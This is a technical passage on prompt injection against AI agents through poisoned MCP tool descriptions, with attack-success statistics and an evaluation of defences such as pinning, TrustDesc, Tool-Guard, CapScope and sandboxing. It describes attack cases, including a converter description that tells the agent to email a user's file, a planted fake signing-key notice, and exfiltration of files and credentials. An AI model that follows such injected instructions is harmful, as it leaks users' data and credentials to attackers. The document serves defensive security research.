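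Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, with an attack success rate of 9.2 percent within fifteen attempts. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July results on a smaller version of the benchmark from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. In those results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 3.1 percent for one attempt and 20.0 percent for fifteen, hardly better than the 20.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Gray Swan ran the September comparison, but Anthropic published both sets of figures and did best in both. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), found few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content,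 as a poisoned tool description does.

The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Opus 5's rate within fifteen attempts rose from 2.0 percent in July to 4.8 percent in September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, with the protections in Anthropic's own software in place. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a user might meet, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Attackers do not choose at random, so that limit may not apply to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not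 establish reliability in other settings.

Anthropic's *System Card* of 22 September 2026 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, although it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluator METR considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. However, greater capability does not necessarily make a model more resistant to injection.

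Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with some human help. The company trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports that 9.26 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The rate was 2.68 percent for Opus 5, with successes in 27 scenarios, and only 0.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, with successes in 7. Yet on the July benchmark of fixed attacks, Sonnet 5 had been about three times as easy to hijack as Opus 5. Attacks learned on older models may transfer better to some successors than to others, so neither test provides a reliable ranking.

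In the two coding tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.3 percent of the time within fifteen attempts on the fixed benchmark, but 9.26 percent of the time on each attempt by Shade. The scenarios differ, so the attacker's skill may not explain the whole gap, but earlier defences had shown the same pattern. Narisetty and colleagues describe how researchers tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks, and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time with attacks designed for each one. Shade did not adapt to Fable 5.1 during the test, and an attacker that did might have succeeded more often.

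Anthropic can reduce these rates with probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With probes, Shade's success against Fable 5.1 fell to 2.05 percent of attempts and 18 scenarios. Because the probes examine tool results, these figures do not show whether the probes would catch an instruction in a tool's description.

### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

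P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single attack attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38 percent, in ten attempts and 99 percent in a hundred. Gray Swan observed 33.6 and 63.0 percent. Other tests show the same gap. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks in which it operated a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 percent for one attempt and 78.6 percent for at least one success in 200 attempts.

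| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Shade | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Shade, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

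The gap implies that the attempts do not all have the same independent chance of success. Some combinations of task and attack work fairly often and others hardly ever, and repetition helps only with the first kind. Suppose that each attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.5 percent of the time in 63 percent of scenarios, and never in the rest. The overall rates would then be 4.7, 34 and 63 percent for one, ten and a hundred attempts, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Three numbers cannot prove this pattern, however. In the remaining 37 percent of scenarios, an attack might succeed once in a thousand attempts, and then a more patient attacker would eventually get through.

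An average rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk. If vulnerability varies between scenarios and the attempts within each are independent, putting the average into the formula overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. The 87 percent calculated earlier for a hundred attempts at 2 percent each would then be too high. But the average understates the danger to a user whose setup is one of the vulnerable ones. The formula also does not account for an attacker who learns from failed attempts and becomes more likely to succeed with each one.

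At very low rates, the formula is close to simple multiplication. On the fixed benchmark, five of the 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 0.07 percent. Multiplying that rate by ten and fifteen gives 0.7 and 1.05 percent, close to the reported 0.7 and 1.0 percent. With so few successes, it is hard to tell whether they cluster.

Someone who publishes a poisoned tool may not care about clustering, because the same description reaches many agents. If N agents read it and it works on a share p of them, the expected number of victims is N × p, even if all the agents have similar setups. At 0.07 percent, a description read by 100,000 agents would hijack about 70. But that rate comes mostly from instructions planted in the content an agent handles during its work. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of malicious MCP servers are closer to the converter example. In those tests, 2 of 465 attacks on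 the older Claude Fable 5 succeeded, which would raise the expected number to about 430.

Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests favor the attacker, since real attackers usually do not know the target's setup and risk being detected each time they try. These limits apply less to someone writing a tool description. Before publishing the converter, the stranger can install it in an ordinary agent running the same public model and try thousands of wordings without any victim seeing the failures. The stranger still has to guess which other tools the user has connected and what the user will ask for, but a mail tool and a request to send something are easy guesses.

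## Checking, rewriting and hiding descriptions before the model reads them

Training changes how a model responds to a poisoned description. A host can also block, rewrite or hide the description before the model reads it. Filters that try to detect malicious text will always miss some attacks, but a few of these methods do not depend on detection.

### What the protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves nearly all the work of checking, rewriting and hiding tool descriptions to the host. Its strict rule on trust covers only a tool's annotations. Its page on tools has no equivalent rule for descriptions, where most attackers put their instructions. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP roadmap schedules the next one for 30 March 2027.

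The Model Context Protocol overview drafted for the same revision goes further. It says that descriptions of a tool's behaviour should be treated as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it calls for hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before every tool call. But it also specifies that words like "must" are binding only in capital letters, and both passages use lower case. The overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), already contained the consent principles.

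Consent also comes late for this kind of attack, because the description has already influenced which call the model asks the user to approve.

### Review at installation

Someone who reads the converter's description before installing it might notice an instruction to send mail to an unknown address. This check usually falls to the user. Ox Security, which sells security products, found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed MCP servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

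The reviewer has to see everything the model will see, including parameter names and default values, and judge whether it is true. A false claim that the mail server requires an archive copy looks much like a real technical requirement. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRUSTDESC* that even experts struggle to tell whether a description matches a tool's behaviour unless they inspect the code carefully.

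### Pinning and its gaps

A review of a description doesn't cover later changes to it. To catch those changes, the host can pin the description by storing its hash, a short string computed from the text that in practice changes whenever the text does. The host recomputes the hash each time it fetches the tool list and, if the hash has changed, withholds the new description until someone has reviewed it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a gateway that intercepts tool calls, includes a function of this kind called schema drift detection.

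Pinning stops the rug pull, in which a server switches to a malicious description after approval. Attackers have made similar delayed changes to skills, which are files of instructions that users install for an agent. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. The July revision of MCP forbids servers from varying their tool lists between connections, but a malicious server can ignore that rule, so the host has to check every list it receives.

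A tool's code can change while its description stays the same. The publisher of the MCP server postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that sent users' data out, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Comparing descriptions would not have revealed that line, but users who had pinned the server's code to an earlier version would have avoided it.

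Pinning a server to one release may not pin the third-party packages it runs. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had fixed to a single release. Over five weeks, 23 of its 69 packages changed and it ran with 15 different sets of packages, because the program that launched it kept fetching newer versions. Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a list of exact package hashes. In 457 starts over the next two weeks, every package list matched the original. The drawback was outdated software. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them were security-sensitive.

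An attacker can also put the malicious text somewhere the hash does not cover. In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a harmless-looking skill that contained a link. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) recounts that the skill passed every check, and that AIR then replaced the text behind the link without having to change the file. A tool description could contain a link too, although the agent would need some way to open it.

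Pinning also relies on the software that enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four major coding agents that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin despite hash pinning. Users had to update the agents themselves to fix it.

### Scanning for suspicious text

A scanner searches descriptions for signs of an attack, such as a request for a private key or an instruction about another tool. It can check thousands of descriptions with little effort and will catch the crudest attacks. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR's skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The skill reached 26,000 agents according to AIR, the only source for that figure.

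Shi and colleagues argue that scanners that remove any tool whose description mentions another tool would miss some attacks and block useful tools. A description can influence calls to a tool without naming it, and many harmless descriptions name other tools. Another detector examines the model's attention weights, which show which parts of the context influenced a decision. Most developers cannot use it because they access their models through an interface that does not expose those weights.

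Promotional text contains even fewer signs of an attack for a scanner to detect. Ye and colleagues describe two MCP servers that both supply documentation for programmers. The description of one tool promises the "highest quality" and "freshest context" and strongly encourages the model to use it for any task involving code. They report that a model may then choose this tool even when the user has explicitly asked for the other server. A scanner strict enough to reject such language would also reject a lot of ordinary marketing.

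### Generating descriptions from code

TrustDesc, a system by Ye and colleagues, discards the publisher's description instead of evaluating it, and writes a new one from the tool's source code in three stages.

TrustDesc first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, then traces the other functions it can reach. A language model then removes code that the tool never uses, because unused code can mislead the model that writes the description. One charting tool's code included a function with options for changing a chart's style, but no call ever supplied them. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet was given the full code, it wrongly inferred that the tool let users change the style.

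The second stage produces a draft. TrustDesc deletes programmers' comments because they could contain an attacker's instructions. It also cuts the names of functions and variables to 20 characters and uses a model to remove promotional words from them. Another model then writes a summary, a list of functions and a parameter schema from what remains.

In the third stage, TrustDesc tests the draft by running the tool. It turns each testable claim into a small task, then has an agent attempt it and a model judge the result. According to one draft, a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool returned an error instead, so TrustDesc corrected the description.

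Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1 percent of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7 percent with the generated ones, so replacing a publisher's text need not make an agent less useful. The original descriptions were often poor. Seven of the 52 did not explain their parameters, and 19 gave only minimal information. Generating a description with Gemini 3 Flash took about 26 seconds and cost $0.013.

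The security evidence is more limited. Ye and colleagues collected seven published attacks and found none of the malicious or misleading wording in the new descriptions. They checked the text by hand and did not measure how agents behaved after reading it.

They also simulated an attacker who renamed functions and variables to make a tool sound better. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the renamed tool between 44.7 and 67.4 percent of the time (50 percent would be an even split). The rate did not rise steadily as the attacker revised the names. But names may still have some influence, since agents chose the best version 67.4 percent of the time, and an attacker could publish that version. With only 12 tools in the test, part of the variation is probably chance.

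TrustDesc assumes that the tool's code is not malicious. It also needs the source code, which rules out tools that run on someone else's computer. Ye and colleagues began with 20 randomly chosen servers and dropped eight because they were remote or required a paid account.

### How malicious tools appear in practice

A larger survey by Ox Security suggests how often these limits matter. Between July and October 2026, the company analysed 542,207 open-source components. It tracked suspicious ones among MCP servers, agent skills and the packages on npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82 percent of the malicious ones were already malicious in the first version Ox observed. The article gives this figure after two about MCP servers, so it may cover only malicious servers rather than malicious components of all four kinds.

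If a component is malicious from the start, pinning only preserves the malicious version. If the 82 percent figure holds for MCP servers, pinning could have protected users from at most 18 percent of the malicious ones, and only if those users had approved a clean version. But the first version Ox observed may not have been the first published, so some of the 82 percent could have started out harmless.

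Ox also found that 67 percent, apparently of MCP servers, ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where outsiders cannot verify the code. It is unclear from the article whether the percentage is of all the servers or only those Ox flagged. A reviewer could read those servers' descriptions but could not check them against the running code, and TrustDesc could not generate new ones.

Ox found problems besides poisoned text in the components it flagged. Of the flagged MCP servers, 22 percent had prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 percent had code that ran during installation or loading. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26 percent and zero. Ox has a commercial interest in these findings and set its own criteria for flagging components.

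### Showing the model only the tools it needs

A host can leave out a tool's description simply because the task does not require the tool. An assistant that is only summarising a meeting does not need a unit converter, so the converter's third-party description need not enter the context.

Shi and colleagues tested this method, known as tool filtering, with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo tasks. Before planning began, the filter removed tools whose descriptions did not fit the user's request. The attack success rate fell from 42.27 to 10.31 percent. The share of tasks the agent completed without an attack also fell, from 78.35 to 69.07 percent. Completion fell most on office tasks, from 77.5 to 57.5 percent. One likely reason is that the tools a task requires often become clear only after the agent has started work, when the filter may already have removed them.

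Filtering does not help when the task needs the poisoned tool. In the running example, the user has asked for a conversion, so the filter keeps the converter's description. The filter also uses the descriptions to decide which tools are relevant, which gives an attacker a reason to make a tool sound useful for everything.

### Planning with separate sets of tools

Shi and colleagues' own defence, Tool-Guard, keeps every tool available but limits which descriptions the model sees together. It divides the tools into an "influenced" set, which is empty at first, and a set of all the others. At each step, it asks the planner for one action from each set:

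a_A ~ π(m_t, {d} for influenced tools)

a_B ~ π(m_t, {d} for the other tools)

As before, m_t is the conversation so far and {d} is the set of visible descriptions. The planner can also output that no tool in the set is suitable. If only one plan contains a tool call, Tool-Guard uses that plan. If both do, it picks one by a fixed rule or at random.

Suppose the stranger's description falsely claims that every conversion must begin by emailing notes.txt to an archive address. At the first step all four tools are in the same set, so the planner reads this claim and may propose the email. Before the host sends anything, a language model makes two checks. The alignment check tests whether the call is a plausible step towards what the user wants, given the calls already made. The suspicion check tests whether the arguments come from the user's request or from earlier tool outputs. The archive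 address comes from neither, so the call should fail the suspicion check.

Tool-Guard then moves the mail tool into the influenced set, because the attacker is trying to misuse it, and leaves the converter where it is. When the planner next plans for the mail tool, its input no longer includes the converter's description. It would probably not propose an email yet, because the quantities aren't ready, while the plan for the other tools would propose reading notes.txt. Once the quantities are ready, the planner can propose the email to Ana without the attacker's instructions in its input. Tool-Guard can also separate whole MCP servers this way. It allows at most three attempts to validate the same call.

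In the main comparison, Shi and colleagues ran 97 tasks on each of five models:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Tool-Guard | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.31% | 1.03% | 59.79% | 58.76% |
| GPT-4o | 43.30% | 2.06% | 54.64% | 58.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.96% | 1.03% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
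| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.58% | 0.00% | 27.84% | 37.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.12% | 1.03% | 72.16% | 67.01% |

In a separate test of attacks designed to evade the defence, Tool-Guard reduced the original attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 10.31 percent to zero. This differs from the result in the table by a single task, and the average over five runs was 0.82 percent. The strongest optimised attack succeeded in 15.45 percent of tasks without Tool-Guard and 2.06 percent with it, or two tasks out of 97. All five models are now old, so these results show that the method can work but give little indication of how much it would add to a current model's own resistance.

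With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. A typical banking task took 15 seconds instead of 4. The defence also blocked some legitimate work. With GPT-4o, the agent failed to summarise an article and send it to a colleague, apparently because the checking model confused this with the attacker's aim of leaking messages.

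Shi and colleagues also tested Tool-Guard on GPT-4o with parts of it removed. With the checks alone, the attack success rate stayed at 2.06 percent, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 58.76 to 26.80 percent. So the checks blocked the attacks, and the separate planning let the agent continue its task afterwards. Because a model makes those checks, Tool-Guard makes harm less likely but can't guarantee that it will block a particular harmful call.

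The published prompts also provide less separation than the design requires. Shi and colleagues attribute the defence's resistance to adapted attacks to keeping poisoned descriptions out of the checks, but the alignment prompt in their appendix includes the description of the tool being called. That is harmless when an attacker is misusing a legitimate mail tool, but if the called tool is itself poisoned, the checking model reads the attacker's text. The planning prompt also lists both sets of tools together and tells the model to choose from only one. If the experiments used that prompt, a poisoned description could still have influenced the choice of a tool in the other set.

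The suspicion check has another gap because it accepts values that appeared in earlier tool outputs. In Invariant Labs' first attack, the agent read a private key and then passed it to the malicious tool. Once read, the key counts as an earlier output, so the defence depends on the alignment check stopping the agent from opening the key file. Promotional descriptions would probably pass both checks, since a call to the promoted tool fits the task and can have ordinary arguments.

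### Descriptions written by the operator

The operator (the person or company running the host) can instead discard every description a server supplies and write new ones. For the converter, one sentence and three parameters would be enough. The operator also has to choose the tool and parameter names, leave out the server's annotations and default values, and have the host translate each call into the form the server expects. None of the stranger's text then reaches the model through the description.

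This guarantee holds even if nobody recognises the attack, but it requires the operator to find out independently what the tool does. An operator who copies a false requirement from the publisher's website puts the attacker's claim back into the model's context.

The main drawback is that an agent can no longer find an unfamiliar tool and start using it, because someone has to describe the tool first. This rules out tools that a website offers through WebMCP when an agent opens a page and, in practice, most of the many thousands in public repositories. A company whose agents use twenty internal tools may hardly notice the restriction, but a general-purpose assistant could do much less.

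Tool outputs can still carry an attack. In Shi and colleagues' formula, the operator now controls {d}, but the results of tool calls still enter m_t. The converter could return the correct weight followed by a false instruction about where to send the mail. MCP also recommends that clients show tools' error messages to the model so that it can correct its calls, so a failed call can deliver the stranger's text too. The operator could have the host accept only a number from the converter and replace its error messages with standard ones. That restriction can't work for a tool that reads mail, because the assistant needs the text that other people wrote.

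## How capability scoping limits a compromised model

An attacker's text can still reach the model through mail and files, so capability scoping is designed for the case where the model is compromised and proposes whatever the attacker wants. The approach comes from research on shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s, when designers had to stop faulty or malicious programs from damaging other people's files.

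### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a mishap about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

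The compiler ran with what Hardy called "authority stemming from two sources", its own and its user's. It had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file, so Hardy called it a confused deputy. Better checks on file names would not have helped much. A rule against sending output to SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a rule protecting the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

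Agents have the same problem. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out in *Authority Is Not a String* that the host uses the user's privileges on whichever files and commands the model names. This is ambient authority, in which naming an object is enough to act on it. In the running example, the mail tool can write to anyone the user can, and the model supplies the recipient's address as text. If that address came from the stranger's description, the mail server would still receive a valid request from the user's account.

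Some common agent frameworks leave this gap open by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools or actions the model can use, but none checks by default whether anyone authorised the values in a call, though developers can add their own check. In a test with LangChain and a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic supplied a fixed model output with an instruction to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the framework executed it.

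### Capabilities, least privilege and complete mediation

Hardy's solution was to give the compiler capabilities, each of which would both identify a file and authorise the compiler to write to it. The compiler would have held one for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

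The idea appears in a 1966 design from MIT for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to an object and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read or write to it. A program referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could not reach anything else. A program could start another and give it some of its own permissions, but not any that it lacked. One purpose was to let programmers test faulty code without risking their other files.

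*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out principles that designers of agent permissions still use. Under least privilege, every program runs with only the privileges its job requires. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Security engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor. In an agent, it sits between the model and the tools and checks each proposed call against the policy, which defines the permitted calls.

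Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what a program may do and refusing everything else, instead of listing what it may not do. If someone leaves a necessary permission off the list, the program stops working and a user soon notices. A danger missing from a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, because the program keeps working.

The credentials agents usually hold are broader than least privilege allows. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary permission such as `email.send` does not specify a recipient. The mail provider would accept a message to anyone, so the host has to enforce the rule that this task may email only Ana.

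### CapScope's three rules

Bouras and colleagues applied these principles in CapScope, which they added to Pi, an open-source coding agent. The model still names files and commands as text but never holds a capability itself. The host keeps a separate set of capabilities for each agent and checks that set to decide whether the agent may make a call.

A capability in CapScope is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect, such as writing a file, and φ is a test that accepts or rejects the arguments of a call. The capability covers a call to tool t with arguments a when t has effect e and φ(a) is true.

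| Effect | Pi's tools | What φ tests |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `read` | The path leads to a permitted folder or something inside it |
| Write | `write`, `edit` | The path leads to a permitted folder or something inside it |
| Exec | `bash` | Every command on the line either searches or lists files or begins with permitted words |

Permission checks have to account for disguised arguments. The path `src/../.ssh/id_rsa` begins in the folder `src` but leads to a private key outside it, so the host works out the real location before comparing it with the permitted folder. The host also splits compound commands and checks each part. Permission to run the test program `pytest` does not cover `pytest && rm -r src`, because the second command, which would delete the source code, needs its own permission.

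Three rules govern how capabilities come into existence and what they allow.

**Mint** creates the permissions. Before any agent reads the project's files, a separate model call receives only the user's request and a list of file names, and proposes the permissions the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and stores it as a ceiling, D. The ceiling stays fixed unless the user approves an addition, an option the researchers turned off in their experiment.

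**Derive** narrows permissions for a sub-agent, a separate agent that handles part of the task. The agent delegating the work requests permissions for it. The host grants a requested capability (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (e, φ) such that, for every possible a,

φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a)

The new test may accept only arguments that the old one accepts. Permission to write anywhere in `src` can be narrowed to permission to write only `src/parser.py`, but never the reverse. A sub-agent can pass on only the permissions it holds. The top-level agent, called the orchestrator, is an exception because it can grant a sub-agent anything within the ceiling, even if its own calls are limited to reading.

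**Invoke** checks every call. The host runs a call only if the agent that proposed it holds a capability that covers it. Otherwise, the host refuses the call and tells the model it was refused. Running a call adds the result to the agent's context but doesn't change the agent's permissions.

Injected text cannot raise the ceiling under these rules. Let A(Σ) be the set of calls that a store of capabilities Σ permits. At the start, the orchestrator's store satisfies

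A(Σ) ⊆ A(D)

Derive gives each sub-agent a store that also satisfies this condition, and Invoke doesn't change any store. So every call the host executes lies within A(D), however many steps the agents take. An attacker's text can change what the agents propose, including which permissions they request for each other, but no proposal can add to D.

This argument assumes that every action with an outside effect passes through the check. It also assumes that the host keeps each agent's capabilities separate and out of the model's reach, and that only the host's code can create or narrow them. The input to the model call that proposes the ceiling must contain nothing the attacker wrote. That input includes file names, and Bouras and colleagues did not evaluate attacks through them. The proposed ceiling may also be wider than the task needs, and the rules would still enforce it as written.

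The tests must also be correct. Mellafe Zuvic found a mistake in an early version of ScopeGate, a reference monitor that refuses payments above a set limit. A payment of NaN, the special value computers use for results that are not numbers, passed because the comparison "NaN is greater than the limit" is always false. The corrected test requires a finite number between zero and the limit. With this test, ScopeGate refused all 48 disguised or malformed calls in the test set. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that spent 40 rounds revising its attacks in response to the reasons for each refusal.

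### The runner and the patcher

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests in the login code. The ceiling lets agents read the project, write in `src`, and run `pytest` and a code checker. The orchestrator assigns running the tests to one sub-agent, the runner, and editing the code to another, the patcher. The runner may read the tests and run `pytest`. Only the patcher can write in `src`.

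An attacker has planted code in the tests that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with instructions to put a new value in `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows that value and could use it to forge login tokens. The runner executes the tests, reads the notice and proposes the edit.

A list of prohibited actions would let this through, because `keys.py` is an ordinary source file and the edit uses no obviously dangerous command. A single set of permissions for the whole task would also let it through, because the repair requires writing in `src` and every agent would share that permission. CapScope refuses the call because the runner has no write capability.

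The runner can still report the notice to the orchestrator as text. If the orchestrator then passed the instruction to the patcher, the patcher's permission would allow the edit. Limiting the patcher to the file that contains the bug would prevent this, unless the bug were in `keys.py`.

### What the 300 runs found

The CapScope evaluation used five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. Every run had an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests after the repair. The model was Qwen3.5-Flash. The planted instruction asked the agent to run one of the project's utilities or write to a project file, which could be a reasonable request in other maintenance work. If the agent complied, it left a distinctive mark on the disk.

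The instruction appeared in one of five places: the README, the project's `AGENTS.md` instruction file, a skill file, a source code comment or the test output. The team compared four policies and ran each combination of policy, project and place three times, for 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs.

| Policy | Attack executed | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
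| Fixed list of prohibitions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Task-wide permissions | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The prohibitions covered familiar dangers such as deleting everything in a folder or reading private keys. They made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary operations. This result partly reflects the choice of attacks, since a crude attempt to read a private key would have failed. But an attacker who knows that a host uses such a list can also choose ordinary operations.

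Almost all of CapScope's protection came from the host blocking the attacker's action, which is the third factor in the formula for the probability of harm. The second factor was still high because CapScope did not make the model much harder to fool. The model proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, or 45 percent, and the host allowed it in 3 of those 34.

All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, which the host loads automatically and the orchestrator normally reads. The instruction succeeded there in 3 of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 under task-wide permissions. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for the attacks that still succeeded. A grant can be wider than the subtask needs, and injected text can influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the host installs the permission the attacker wants. In either case the action was within the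 ceiling.

None of the five places tested was a tool description. CapScope would check a call prompted by a poisoned description like any other, so the ceiling would still hold. Of the places tested, `AGENTS.md` is the most like a tool description, because both are usually in the context before the model proposes anything. If the orchestrator reads a poisoned description, the attacker can try to influence every grant it makes, so the overall attack success rate of 3 in 75 may be too low an estimate for this kind of attack.

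The experiment is also limited because it used only one model and five small repairs. Larger jobs would need more permissions, which would be harder to predict from a list of file names. Even if the 75 CapScope runs were independent, 3 successes would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 11 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the ceiling lacked permission to write the file that needed fixing. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit, but the orchestrator never passed it to an agent that could make it. The other three ended with working code but ran out of time. CapScope's mean time was more than twice that of the unrestricted agent, partly because five runs reached the 900-second limit. Without them, the mean would be about 274 seconds. In 27 of the 34 runs in which the model proposed the attack, it did so repeatedly,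 and each refusal led to another model call. A user who was present could have stopped this after the first attempt.

A larger experiment with business software also found strong protection, though it left more work unfinished. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) placed a reference monitor between agents and mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. The data owner sets the maximum permissions, and each agent's policy can only narrow them. The benchmark had 3,621 trials on 71 tasks. Across four models whose prompts already told them to follow the rules, forbidden changes went through in 5.5 percent of trials without the monitor and in none with it. A broader measure, which also counted protected data reaching the model or its answer, fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent.

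The share of tasks the agents completed fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. Twelve of the 71 tasks required an action the policy was meant to deny or postpone, and the agents completed none of those with the monitor in place. They completed about 73 percent of the other 59. Millstone and colleagues chose tasks on which the policy would usually have to intervene, so the drop could be smaller in ordinary use.

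### Why a permitted command still needs a sandbox

CapScope lets the runner start `pytest`, but `pytest` then executes whatever code is in the tests. The attacker who planted the false notice could instead have planted code that edits `keys.py`. Only the permitted command would be visible to the host, and the attacker would not need to deceive any model. CapScope also lets search commands such as `grep` look outside an agent's permitted folder, and it does not check redirection, the shell feature that writes a command's output to a file. Bouras and colleagues leave these cases to a sandbox.

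A sandbox lets a program reach only the files and network connections it has explicit permission to use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the agent's commands and on any scripts or programs those commands start. The sandbox restricts both files and the network because neither restriction is enough alone. Without network limits, code could send out a private key it was able to read, and without file limits, code could alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

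*Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, describes a stricter setup. All network traffic goes through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to 205 approved domains and refuses the rest. A firewall rejects any traffic not sent through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent has started. The agent can write only to its workspace and a few temporary and supporting folders.

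Even this would not protect `keys.py`, because the file is part of the workspace. To stop the planted test code from changing it, the runner's sandbox would have to make `src` read-only, while the patcher's sandbox would have to allow writes there. Each agent therefore needs its own sandbox restrictions, just as it needs its own permissions.

Network limits can be too broad in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. A malicious file contained instructions for the agent to upload other files to Anthropic's service using the attacker's access key. The proxy allowed the connection because the agent needs that domain to function, and the files went to the attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function available there. In CapScope's terms, φ tested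 only the destination. Anthropic's fix also checks that the request carries the access token issued for that session.

A sandbox can also stop an attack contained in the user's own request. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that contained a hidden instruction to send out cloud credentials. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. CapScope would have treated that prompt as trusted and might have created the permissions the attacker needed. A sandbox that always blocks access to the credentials folder and unknown domains would have stopped the transfer.

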